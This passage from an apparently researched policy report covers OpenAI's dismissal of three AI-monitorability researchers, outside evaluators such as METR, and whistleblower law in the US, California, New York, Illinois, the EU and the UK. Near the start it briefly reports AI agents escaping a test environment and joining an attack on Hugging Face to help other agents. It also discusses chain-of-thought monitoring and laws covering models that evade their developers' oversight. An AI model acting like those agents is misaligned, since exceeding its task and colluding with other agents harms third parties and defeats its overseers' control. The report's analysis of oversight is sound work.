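A test of this sort needs fewer interviews than an incident inquiry, because the evaluators can see for themselves whether the monitor catches them. It also lets outsiders check the company's claims. On 29 October, for instance, OpenAI said that it had replayed the July records through its new monitors and that they had flagged the Hugging Face attack more than 30 hours ahead. Replaying a known attack is an easy test, since the developers may have tuned the monitors with that attack in mind, and evaluators can set a harder one by inventing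 new attacks.

### What the three researchers were working on

The dismissed researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, had all worked on monitorability, the extent to which people can detect what an AI system is doing and why, in particular by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak jointly led a paper that described the chain of thought as a "rare glimpse into how AI agents make decisions" and argued for preserving it. Wang and leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta were co-authors.

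In the Hugging Face inquiry, for example, Wijk and colleagues read the agents' reasoning and found that many had recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but had joined in to help the other agents. They could not have learned this from a log of the agents' actions alone.

Greenblatt drafted the proposal against designs with unwritten reasoning, and Balesni shared it on Slack with the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and others. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that he sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets after OpenAI authorised him to speak with Greenblatt about it.

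Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for the METR inquiry. The inquiry's scope caused some friction inside the company. Mia Glaese, the vice-president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property, while Korbak argued that METR would not get enough access. He communicated with Greenblatt through OpenAI's Slack and on Signal.

Wang had campaigned for slower development. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, an NPR report, credits her with the word "pacing" for this idea, citing the researchers' letter.

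### The leak inquiry and the dismissals

On 1 September The Information reported that Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but made less of its thinking visible. Pachocki called the reporting "confused" on X, but also voiced concern about an industry race towards models that nobody can monitor. Within weeks an OpenAI official told staff that the company was investigating the leak.

Security investigators then called in Balesni, Korbak, Wang and some other employees, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and wanted to see the researchers' Signal chats with him. The investigators found that some of the three had set those chats to delete messages automatically. About a week later, OpenAI summoned the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them. Free Press Journal gives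 the date as 1 October.

The three researchers say OpenAI gave them different explanations. Korbak says he was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote on 8 October, in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces. Balesni says he was told he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply that he had leaked intellectual property. Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She had once needed access to that mailbox for work, and says she asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove her access. She says that in September she opened a sensitive message by mistake, reported it immediately and did not share it.

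Greenblatt denies having leaked confidential information to The Information. METR has since hired him.

On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. They urged the company to keep its promise to bring in outside evaluators, to ensure its models remain monitorable, and to keep its safety researchers in open dialogue with others in the field. In a passage quoted by thezvi, they also asked for clear rules on how staff may work with external safety organisations, so that nobody would have to guess "where the shifting lines now are". OpenAI's leaders had evidently seen the letter before it was published, because an unnamed research leader had answered it in a staff memo the previous day. The leader "strongly" agreed with the recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

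OpenAI replied publicly on 9 October. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company accused the researchers of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they violated clear policies on sensitive information. OpenAI denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or to speaking out.

### What is agreed, disputed and unpublished

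Neither side appears to contest these points in public:

- Korbak's work for OpenAI included dealing with METR.
- Korbak used Signal, an app OpenAI had not approved, to communicate with Greenblatt.
- Wang could still open an executive's mailbox. OpenAI says it had no problem with the access itself.
- OpenAI should work with outside evaluators and keep its models monitorable.

They disagree about the following:

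- OpenAI says all three mishandled sensitive information. They say they never shared its confidential information with anyone outside the company.
- OpenAI calls its policies clear. The researchers say staff have to guess what those policies allow.
- OpenAI denies that safety advocacy played any part. Korbak believes that his warnings about monitorability were the reason.
- Wang says OpenAI dismissed her over the mailbox. OpenAI's remark about the access implies that its complaint was something else.

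Nobody has published these facts:

- which rule each researcher broke, with what information and on what date
- what the Signal messages contained, some of which have presumably been deleted
- the exact terms on which OpenAI let Balesni and Korbak speak with Greenblatt
- who gave The Information its story about Astra
- how OpenAI has treated less critical employees who broke the same rules

### How much weight OpenAI's denial deserves

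OpenAI told NPR that each of the three researchers had violated its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. If that is right, the researchers' public accounts are incomplete. The company may have good reasons to withhold the details, since publishing them could reveal the information it wants to protect, harm the researchers' reputations or weaken its case if they sue.

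OpenAI's earlier behaviour supports the denial to some extent. The company chose Korbak, an outspoken employee, as its contact for METR. He had posted publicly that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so. The investigators also questioned other people, and there is no report that OpenAI dismissed them. The company also had reason to be nervous, because its staff had found the hidden recorder in an executive conference room on 30 September, the day before the dismissals.

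The fact that all three were prominent safety advocates is weaker evidence of bad faith than it seems. The investigators suspected that a leak had gone through Greenblatt, so they were bound to look at people who talked to him. Most of those people were probably safety researchers with views like his, so even an honest investigation would have started with the same names.

All three researchers say they never received a written account of what they had mishandled, which is a better argument for their side. A company with proof of a serious leak could normally explain the accusation to the accused person, even if it told nobody else. OpenAI's stated agreement with the letter's recommendations is weak evidence either way because, as thezvi points out, the company would have expressed support whether or not it meant it.

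The dismissals could also have a less sinister cause than retaliation. Balesni later said that part of him wished it had been "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep". A manager who is tired of an employee's criticism may also dismiss him for a real breach that deserved only a warning. As with Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024, checking for this would require someone to compare the findings with how OpenAI handled similar breaches by other staff, which the board's safety committee could do in confidence. The public evidence is not enough to establish that the penalties were proportionate or that the researchers' safety work caused them.

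### The alleged effect on colleagues, and the questions from Congress

Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. Wang worried that employees would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". These reports come from people with a grievance, and no current employee appears to have confirmed them under their own name. The lack of confirmation is weak evidence either way, because employees would have reason to stay out of the dispute whether they were frightened or content. In November, OpenAI staff were evidently still talking to reporters about unsafe models, though anonymously.

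If the fear is real, it would harm evaluators in a way that is hard to see from their reports, because an evaluator can count the documents a lab refuses to hand over but not the employees who decided not to mention a problem. To use invented figures, if 20 people knew about a skipped test and the dismissals cut each person's chance of telling her from 10% to 2%, her chance of hearing about it would fall from about 88% to about 33%, with no change in her contract.

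Members of Congress had been pressing OpenAI about the incident since August. Representative Greg Casar of Texas wrote to the company on 10 August and was dissatisfied with its reply. In a follow-up letter, he called its unwillingness to provide the information "deeply concerning" and pointed out that METR itself had listed whether there was a broader pattern as an open question. The outside inquiry had been too narrow to answer it.

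On 29 October Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote again, this time about the dismissals. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, reports that they asked Sam Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. The letter contained 11 sets of questions, with answers due by 13 November. It is unclear whether OpenAI met the deadline. None of the three researchers appears to have sued the company by early December.

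Korbak's specific fear that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to shut out evaluators has not come true so far. METR published the results of the monitoring pilot three weeks after the dismissals, and OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators in November. One agreement limits what Apollo Research may publish from conversations with employees, but OpenAI does not appear to have published a matching rule on what employees may say.

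### What a written rule would have had to specify

Greenblatt's changing roles show how much detail such a rule needs. Within a few months he wrote an outside proposal about model designs, worked inside OpenAI as an investigator, was suspected of receiving a leak and was employed by METR. A rule that approved contact with METR and Redwood would have let staff talk to him about anything, while one limited to the Hugging Face incident would not have covered Balesni's conversations about monitorability. For each outsider, the lab would need to record the permitted subjects, the dates and the manager who gave permission. Balesni and OpenAI could then have checked whether the conversations were permitted.

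The rule could also let employees tell evaluators how a planned design would affect monitorability, but not how the design works. Some cases would still be unclear, so staff would need a named person to ask, who must answer in writing within, say, two working days. The rule should state whether the employee may go ahead if no answer comes in time.

Deciding which channels staff can use to talk to evaluators is harder. A lab has good reason to want a record of what its staff tell outsiders, and if messages delete themselves, no one can confirm an innocent employee's account. But an employee who wants to tell METR that a manager is hiding a test result will not do it on the company's Slack, where investigators can search her messages. The lab could approve at least one channel that its own staff cannot read and have the evaluator keep the messages. If the lab later accused the employee of leaking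 a secret, the evaluator and a member of the board's safety committee could check the relevant messages without showing the rest to her managers.

Wang's case needs a different provision, because it did not begin with an outsider. The rule could require the IT department to remove unused access to a mailbox within a week of a request. It could also count promptly reporting an accidental opening as compliance. This would protect Wang if events happened as she describes them, but not someone who went on reading the executive's email.

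Finally, the rule should say what happens when the lab suspects a breach, including whether investigators may ask to see a personal phone and what follows if an employee refuses. Before dismissing anyone who works with an evaluator, the lab could be required to give that person a written allegation that identifies the information and the rule, allow a few days for a reply, and send both documents to a director not involved in the dispute. If one of the three did pass on a secret design, OpenAI could have proved it to that director without publishing the design. If the only breach was an unapproved app, the director could have asked why a warning was not enough.

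## What the law protects

A lab cannot change statutes the way it can change its own rules on what staff may tell outsiders. In the United States, however, most statutes that protect whistleblowers in private companies cover only reports of illegal conduct, and much of what worries lab staff is legal. For example, no federal statute sets how long a lab must test a model before using it, or forbids training a model whose reasoning nobody can read.

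### Dangers that break no law

*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) uses the July attack on Hugging Face to illustrate a gap in federal whistleblower law. If an OpenAI employee had realised beforehand that agents could escape their test environment and had told a government body, it is unclear whether federal law would have protected them, because running a weak test environment is not in itself illegal. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act, which protects only government employees, covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety even if nobody has broken a law. A civil servant who gave a similar warning about a government system would therefore be in a better position.

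Protection for private-sector staff grew one industry at a time, usually after a scandal. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after the energy company Enron collapsed, and the Dodd-Frank Act after the 2008 financial crisis, so both laws deal with financial wrongdoing.

Courts have applied the danger standard to civil servants for decades, and it excludes vague fears because the danger must be specific as well as substantial. Both points weigh against the arguments for protecting only reports of illegal conduct. One argument is that a judge can look up what the law forbids, whereas an engineer and her manager may sincerely disagree about whether a model is dangerous. Another is that a manager might hesitate to dismiss an employee who performs poorly but has recently warned of a catastrophe.

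### Federal rules that already help

The 2024 complaint about OpenAI's exit agreements was based on the SEC's Rule 21F-17. The rule forbids even a threat to enforce a confidentiality agreement against someone who contacts the commission about a possible securities violation. It also applies to private companies. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 because its separation agreements made departing staff give up whistleblower awards.

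A safety problem can become a securities matter if the company misleads investors about it. Suppose a lab tells investors that it tests every model's hacking ability before use, and an engineer finds that the lab skipped one of these tests. She can report the false statement to the SEC, and the lab cannot use her confidentiality agreement to stop her. If the lab had told investors nothing about its tests, she would probably have no securities violation to report.

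The order in which an employee reports can also matter. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held that Dodd-Frank's ban on retaliation protects only people who have reported to the SEC. An engineer who is fired after complaining only to her manager cannot use it. Sarbanes-Oxley does protect internal reports of shareholder fraud, but mainly at publicly traded companies, such as Google's parent company and Meta.

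The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives her immunity under trade-secret law if she discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. She could show a lawyer the test database's records to find out whether the lab had broken a law. The immunity does not cover disclosures to a journalist or an outside evaluator, and it does not stop the lab from dismissing her. Employers are supposed to mention the immunity in their confidentiality agreements. If they don't, they lose the right to some damages and legal fees if they later sue that employee over a secret.

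Another federal law may come closer to filling the gap for some lab staff. Since 2013 it has protected employees of federal contractors who report certain kinds of wrongdoing to Congress, inspectors general and other listed officials. It covers reports of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety as well as illegal conduct. A lab that sells its models to federal agencies may count as a federal contractor. But a court might require the danger to have some connection to the government's contract, and a warning about an unreleased model might have none.

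### Who and what California covers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. *California SB 53* (2025), in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the act's text. The whistleblower rules apply to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 calculations.

The main protections are for a "covered employee", who is responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and harmful theft of a model's weights. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe and the developer was not running a test designed to provoke it. People who test models for dangerous abilities, guard the weights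 or study how well models can be monitored probably qualify. A finance analyst who sees the compute budget probably doesn't. The definition does not mention contractors.

A covered employee can report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety that results from a "catastrophic risk". The statute defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three kinds of behaviour by the model:

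- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

This excludes a lot of serious harm. If a chatbot encouraged 60 people to injure themselves in 60 separate conversations, an employee would struggle to call that a single incident. A fall in the company's share price also does not count as property damage.

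The employee is protected even if she turns out to be wrong, as long as she had reasonable cause for her belief. But the statute sets no probability threshold for a "foreseeable and material" risk. A tester who thinks a model has a 1% chance of helping someone kill thousands of people cannot tell from the text whether that risk qualifies.

### When skipping a test breaks California law

SB 53 protects covered employees who report safety concerns above the catastrophic threshold, and also those who report violations of the act's transparency rules, however small the danger. Sayidali and colleagues mention only the first protection, so their description is too narrow. The transparency rules require a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to comply with it. A breach can cost the company up to $1 million.

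The engineer who found that her lab had opened a model to all staff without a hacking test can now report a violation of California law if the lab's published framework requires the test. When Bommasani and colleagues described a similar case in 2025, it might have broken no law. She may not be a covered employee under SB 53, since she repairs databases, but the act preserves the state's general whistleblower statute for everyone else. That statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects any employee who has reasonable cause to believe she is reporting a violation of law to a government agency or to someone with authority over her.

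The engineer's protection depends on what the company puts in its compliance framework. A lab may keep a more demanding voluntary policy alongside the framework it uses to comply with the law. If only the voluntary policy requires the test, she may have no violation to report. Nathan Calvin's criticism that Anthropic's compliance framework contains no binding provisions on internal deployment therefore matters to the company's staff as well as to regulators. SB 53 also gives labs a reason to put fewer commitments in their frameworks, because they can't violate commitments they leave out.

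Protection also depends on who receives the report. SB 53 protects a covered employee who tells the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee who has authority to investigate or correct the problem. The list leaves out other colleagues and California's Office of Emergency Services, even though that office collects reports of critical safety incidents from developers and the public. A tester who writes to the office about a danger that breaks no law may therefore be unprotected. If she is reporting a violation, the general statute should still protect her.

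### The anonymous channel and the remedies

Large developers must also give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. An employee need only believe in good faith that the information indicates a catastrophic danger or a violation. The company must update the employee every month on the status of its investigation and the actions it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those the employee has accused.

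For these reports, the law fills a gap in OpenAI's voluntary policy, which sets no deadline for answering a safety concern. It also ensures that directors hear of the reports regardless of what a compliance officer decides. Luskin (2025) criticizes the law's protections in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, but counts the secure channel among its useful features. The law's weakness is that it sets no deadline for finishing an investigation, so a company could write "still under review" every month while staff went on using the model.

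If a lab punishes a covered employee, she can sue. She must first show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the punishment. The lab must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons. This standard requires the lab to show that its claim is highly probable. If a judge thinks there is a 60% chance that the lab would have dismissed her anyway, the lab loses on that point, although it would win under the ordinary civil standard.

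She can also ask a judge for an order before the trial, which could presumably reinstate her temporarily. The judge must consider whether the lab's conduct would make her colleagues afraid to use their rights, and the lab cannot suspend the order by appealing. If she wins, the court can make the lab pay her legal fees. The $1 million penalty covers breaches of the framework, false statements and missing reports, but not retaliation.

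If Tomek Korbak brought a claim over his dismissal from OpenAI, he would probably count as a covered employee. SB 53 would not protect his conversations with METR as such, because METR is not on the list of recipients. But he believes OpenAI dismissed him for his warnings about monitorability, and those might qualify for protection if he gave them to someone with authority over him. He would also need reasonable cause to believe that the danger was catastrophic, for example because a model nobody could monitor might evade its developer's control. OpenAI would then have to prove that it would have dismissed him for mishandling information anyway. Its best evidence would be how it treated less critical employees who broke the same rules, but it has not published that information.

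An earlier dismissal would fit the statute less well. Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, a few weeks after she opposed a product launch and warned about children's safety. OpenAI denies any connection and says it fired her for discriminating against a male employee, an accusation she denies. Harm to children through a chatbot would rarely meet the definition of a catastrophic risk, so she would probably have to argue under the general statute that she had reported something illegal.

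The attorney general must publish anonymised information about covered employees' reports every year, starting on 1 January 2027. The reports themselves are exempt from public-records requests, which protects the lab's secrets and the people who make the reports.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 without any whistleblower protections. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the version signed in December 2025 protected employees, contractors, subcontractors and corporate officers who reported safety concerns, but lawmakers deleted the whole section in March 2026. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* places the deletion before the governor first signed the bill. The law firm Davis Polk also confirms that the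 final act has no such protections.

The deletion did less damage than it might have elsewhere, because New York's general whistleblower law, section 740 of its Labor Law, already covers substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. It also protects former employees and many independent contractors. If a researcher in a lab's New York office thinks a model could kill ten people, she can report that danger even though it is far below California's threshold of more than 50. She normally has to make a good-faith effort to tell her employer before going to a public body, but exceptions include an imminent and serious danger.

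Illinois followed California more closely. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, and it also takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed in May, defined covered employees in almost the same words as California's law. McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight* describes confidential reporting channels and a duty to notify staff of their rights, by workplace notice or once a year in writing. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists stronger internal reporting duties among the law's differences from California's and New York's.

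The new act creates no right for individuals to sue, according to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. But it amends the state's general Whistleblower Act, under which employees can sue, to forbid retaliation against people who disclose violations in good faith. Since 2025 the general act has also covered disclosures about substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. An Illinois engineer who is not a covered employee could still have a claim.

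### The European Union

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in listed fields, such as product safety and data protection. Since 2 August 2026 it has also applied to breaches of the AI Act. Each member state implements the directive through its own law, so the details vary by country.

The directive protects many more people than SB 53 does. It covers employees, self-employed contractors, subcontractors' staff, job applicants, shareholders and former workers. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. A worker may also go directly to the authorities. If she suffers harm after reporting, the court presumes retaliation unless her employer proves otherwise. In California she would first have to show that her report contributed to the harm.

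Whistleblower protection in the EU still depends mostly on a breach of the law, but the AI Act makes more of a lab's safety work a legal duty. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Failing to test a model's hacking ability could breach these duties even if the company's own policy did not mention such a test. The EU's whistleblower directive also covers conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules without formally breaking them, which might include running a test too briefly to find anything.

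In November 2025 the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened an online tool for reporting suspected breaches by their developers. People can submit reports in any official EU language and remain anonymous while answering the office's questions. For about the first eight months after the tool opened, the directive did not specifically protect people who reported breaches of the AI Act. An engineer in San Francisco can also use the tool, but it is doubtful that any European country's employment law would help her if her Californian employer dismissed her.

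The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, goes further. Developers can voluntarily follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its examples of a healthy risk culture include telling workers every year about the company's whistleblower policy and not retaliating against a worker who gives the authorities information about systemic risks. The worker needs reasonable grounds to believe the information but does not have to identify a breach of the law. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. However, signatories make this commitment to the Commission, and a dismissed worker probably could not enforce it in court.

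### The United Kingdom

The UK relies on its general whistleblowing law, the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, which matters most for Google DeepMind's staff in London. A worker can report a danger to anyone's health or safety, even if it involves nothing illegal, as long as she reasonably believes that the information shows such a danger and that reporting it is in the public interest. No contract can take this right away, and if her employer dismisses her for using it, her compensation has no upper limit.

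She can report to her employer or to a regulator on an official list. The UK has no single AI regulator, so she might struggle to work out which listed body deals with a model that helps people carry out cyberattacks. If she picks a body that isn't responsible for the subject, she has to meet stricter conditions.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate on 15 May 2025 with five co-sponsors, three of them Democrats. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report an "AI violation" or an "AI security vulnerability". An AI violation is either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. A security vulnerability is any lapse that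 could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI. The wide access to OpenAI's code that staff complained about to their leaders would fit that definition well.

The bill would protect reports to regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress, supervisors and colleagues with the authority to act. An employee who suffers retaliation would complain to the Labor Department and could seek a jury trial in federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. An employment contract could not waive these rights or require arbitration.

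Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), like other summaries of the bill, gives employees six years to file a claim, which could mislead someone who waits. The six years apply to the lawsuit, which also has a limit of three years from when the employee learned the relevant facts. Before suing, she has to complain to the Labor Department under procedures borrowed from an aviation law, which allows only 90 days. Unless Congress or the courts loosen that rule, an employee who spends four months looking for another job before complaining could lose her claim.

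If she wins, she gets her job back and double the pay she lost. Someone who earned $400,000 a year and was out of work for 18 months would receive $1.2 million, plus interest and legal costs. The bill has no provision for shares, so if she had also lost $3 million in unvested shares, she would have to persuade the court to include them in her other damages.

In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis for the AI Whistleblower Initiative, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill but want to delete the words about failing to respond appropriately. As drafted, the employee may have to prove both that there was a danger and that the company dealt with it badly. The bill does not define an appropriate response, so a lab could claim that almost anything it had done was appropriate. An employee usually can't see everything her company is doing about a danger, particularly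 if another team is handling it in secret. That makes the response hard for her to judge, even if one defends the wording as a way of giving companies a chance to fix problems first.

They also want to add breaches of state AI laws, protection against retaliation through an employee's visa, and a presumption that any punishment within 90 days of a report is retaliation. Unlike SB 53, the bill does not expressly let a judge intervene before the case is decided.

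The bill has not become law. It went to the Senate's health, education, labor and pensions committee, whose chairman received a letter of support from 22 groups in June 2025, as Grassley's office announced in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. It was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500. Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical terms in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Lawmakers were still negotiating parts of that bill in late November, and it is unclear whether the whistleblower terms will survive. If neither those terms nor the original bill passes before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill.

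### Could federal law remove the state protections?

SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 directing federal agencies to challenge "onerous" state AI laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so an act of Congress is the bigger threat to state protections.

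In September, Senate leaders discussed a bill that would require AI companies to take reasonable precautions against harm. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that one part would have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks. The talks had stalled by the end of the month (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). In the House, Democrat Lori Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only less strict state laws, according to Politico, as cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

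Whether such a bill would remove whistleblower protections depends on its wording. If it overrode state laws on catastrophic AI risk but did not mention employment, a court might well leave California's ban on retaliation in place, since the ban is part of the state's Labor Code. But the duty to follow a published framework would probably disappear. Skipping a required test would then no longer break California law, so the database engineer could lose her protection even though the general whistleblower statute remained in force.

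If Congress overrode only "less stringent" state laws, courts would have to decide whether SB 53 is less stringent than Grassley's bill. That would be awkward because Grassley's bill covers more people and more kinds of danger, while SB 53 offers faster help from a judge and requires an anonymous channel. Congress could avoid this by adding a sentence that preserves every state remedy for retaliation and the state duties that employees may report on.

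### Four invented cases

In the first case, a safety tester finds that her lab skipped a hacking test and tells a regulator. In the second, an infrastructure engineer sees that the lab is giving safety research 4% of its compute after promising 20%, and tells the authorities. In the third, a contractor tells an outside evaluator that the lab left bad results out of the records it supplied. In the fourth, a researcher gives a journalist internal documents about a dangerous model.

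The table assumes each person works in the place named at the top of the column. The entries are interpretations of the laws, and a court might disagree.

| Case | California | US federal law now | Grassley's bill | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tester tells a regulator | Yes, if the framework required the test or the danger is catastrophic | Only in special cases, such as misled investors | Probably, if the danger is substantial and specific | Probably | Yes, if the regulator is the right one |
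| Engineer reports a broken compute promise | Only if she reasonably believes it breaks a law | Only in special cases, such as misled investors | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Contractor tells an evaluator | No | No | No | Only if the evaluator receives reports for the lab | Possibly, if the lab authorised such reports |
| Researcher tells a journalist | No | No | No | Under strict conditions | Under strict conditions |

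The tester is the best protected almost everywhere. In California she should be safe if she writes to the attorney general and the lab's framework required the test. Grassley's bill might protect her less reliably than the table suggests. If the lab ran the missing test the day after she complained, it could argue that it had responded appropriately and that there had never been an AI violation. She would answer that she reasonably believed there was one when she reported it, which is all the bill requires.

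The engineer has seen the lab break a promise about compute, which is not usually illegal. Her best argument in California would be about the lab's public statements. SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, so she could report the lab if it claimed to be keeping its promise. But the law excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A lab whose promise was as ambiguous as OpenAI's could reply that it had always meant 20% of an older, smaller total. Her case would be stronger if the lab had written the percentage, the starting amount and the dates into its legal framework.

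The contractor may have found the most serious problem of the four, because the lab may have deceived the people checking its work. Grassley's bill and the EU directive both protect contractors, but a report to an evaluator may not be covered, since an evaluator is neither a government agency nor the contractor's boss. The directive lets a company appoint an outside body to receive internal reports, and British law treats a disclosure as made to the employer if the worker used a procedure that the employer had authorised. A lab that encourages its staff to confide in METR could give them some legal protection in Europe by naming METR in its reporting policy. The evaluator's own employee might then take the contractor's information to the government, and the lab might retaliate by ending her access. Gitau and colleagues point out that Grassley's bill would not clearly cover her, because the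 lab is not her employer.

Neither the American laws above nor the trade-secret immunity would protect the researcher who went to a journalist. The EU directive would protect her if she had first reported to the authorities and they had failed to take appropriate action in time, or if she reasonably believed that the danger was imminent or that the authorities were unlikely to deal with it. British law sets comparable conditions and also requires that going to the press was reasonable. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to add a similar exception for when other reports have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious. The argument for keeping the exception narrow is that a regulator can keep a model design confidential, while a newspaper might print it. A researcher could reduce that risk by describing the danger without handing over the design, but doing so would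 not protect her from dismissal under present American law.

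## Open letters, resignations and public disclosure

An employee who has failed to change a decision inside her lab can still raise it outside the lab by signing a joint letter, resigning and explaining why, giving information to a journalist, or reporting to a regulator. The lab rarely has to answer her directly, so the result depends largely on what it would lose by ignoring her.

### Why a lab might listen

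Labs can't easily replace the people who train their models, because few others have done this work and rivals want to hire them too. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that AI companies are afraid their staff will decide they are "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and recruit talent. He also thinks many people at the companies want to do the right thing, so a good argument may sometimes be enough to persuade them. Press attention increases the pressure, since potential recruits and members of Congress who don't read safety reports may still read about a resignation.

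One resignation does a large lab little harm, but hundreds at once would be a serious problem. When nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave in November 2023, Sam Altman was back as chief executive within days. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* points out that those employees held shares that would be worth millions of dollars if the company did well commercially. They were therefore protecting their own money as well as supporting Altman, whereas staff who ask for a slower launch are usually asking for something that could reduce the value of their shares.

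People who agree can still find it hard to act together. Suppose 200 researchers think a launch is too fast, but each will sign a letter only if at least 50 others already have. Nobody will sign first, so the letter gets no signatures. An organiser can solve this by collecting names in confidence and publishing them once she has enough. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees used a joint letter this way in 2026, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of AI. They wrote that the government was trying to divide the companies, and that this "only works if none of us know where the others stand", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

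### What each route can reveal

| Route | What it can reveal | What it costs the person | Must the company answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint letter | Shared opinions and demands, but little evidence, because every signatory has to accept the text | Little if many sign, more for a few named critics | No |
| Public resignation | Opinions and general impressions, within the limits of the confidentiality agreement | Salary, unvested shares and perhaps later jobs at other labs | No |
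| Disclosure to a journalist | Documents and specific events | Dismissal or a lawsuit if the company finds the source | No, though reporters normally ask for comment |
| Report to a regulator | The most detail, sometimes including trade secrets | A risk of retaliation, with some legal protection | Only to the regulator, and only if it has the power to demand an answer |

A regulator may be able to demand the records that would confirm a whistleblower's report, but the public may never learn the outcome. For example, the 2024 complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission about OpenAI's exit agreements alleged four violations and has led to no publicly known penalty.

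The press reports on the same agreements are the best evidence that disclosure can change what a lab does. OpenAI's managers had known about the clause on vested shares for about a month, but dropped it within a week of Vox's first article. The company might have dropped it eventually anyway, but the publicity very probably determined the timing. The journalists had documents that OpenAI could not plausibly deny, and the company could fix the problem by sending letters. An employee who wants a lab to delay a training run is asking for something much more expensive, usually with less proof.

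### The Right to Warn

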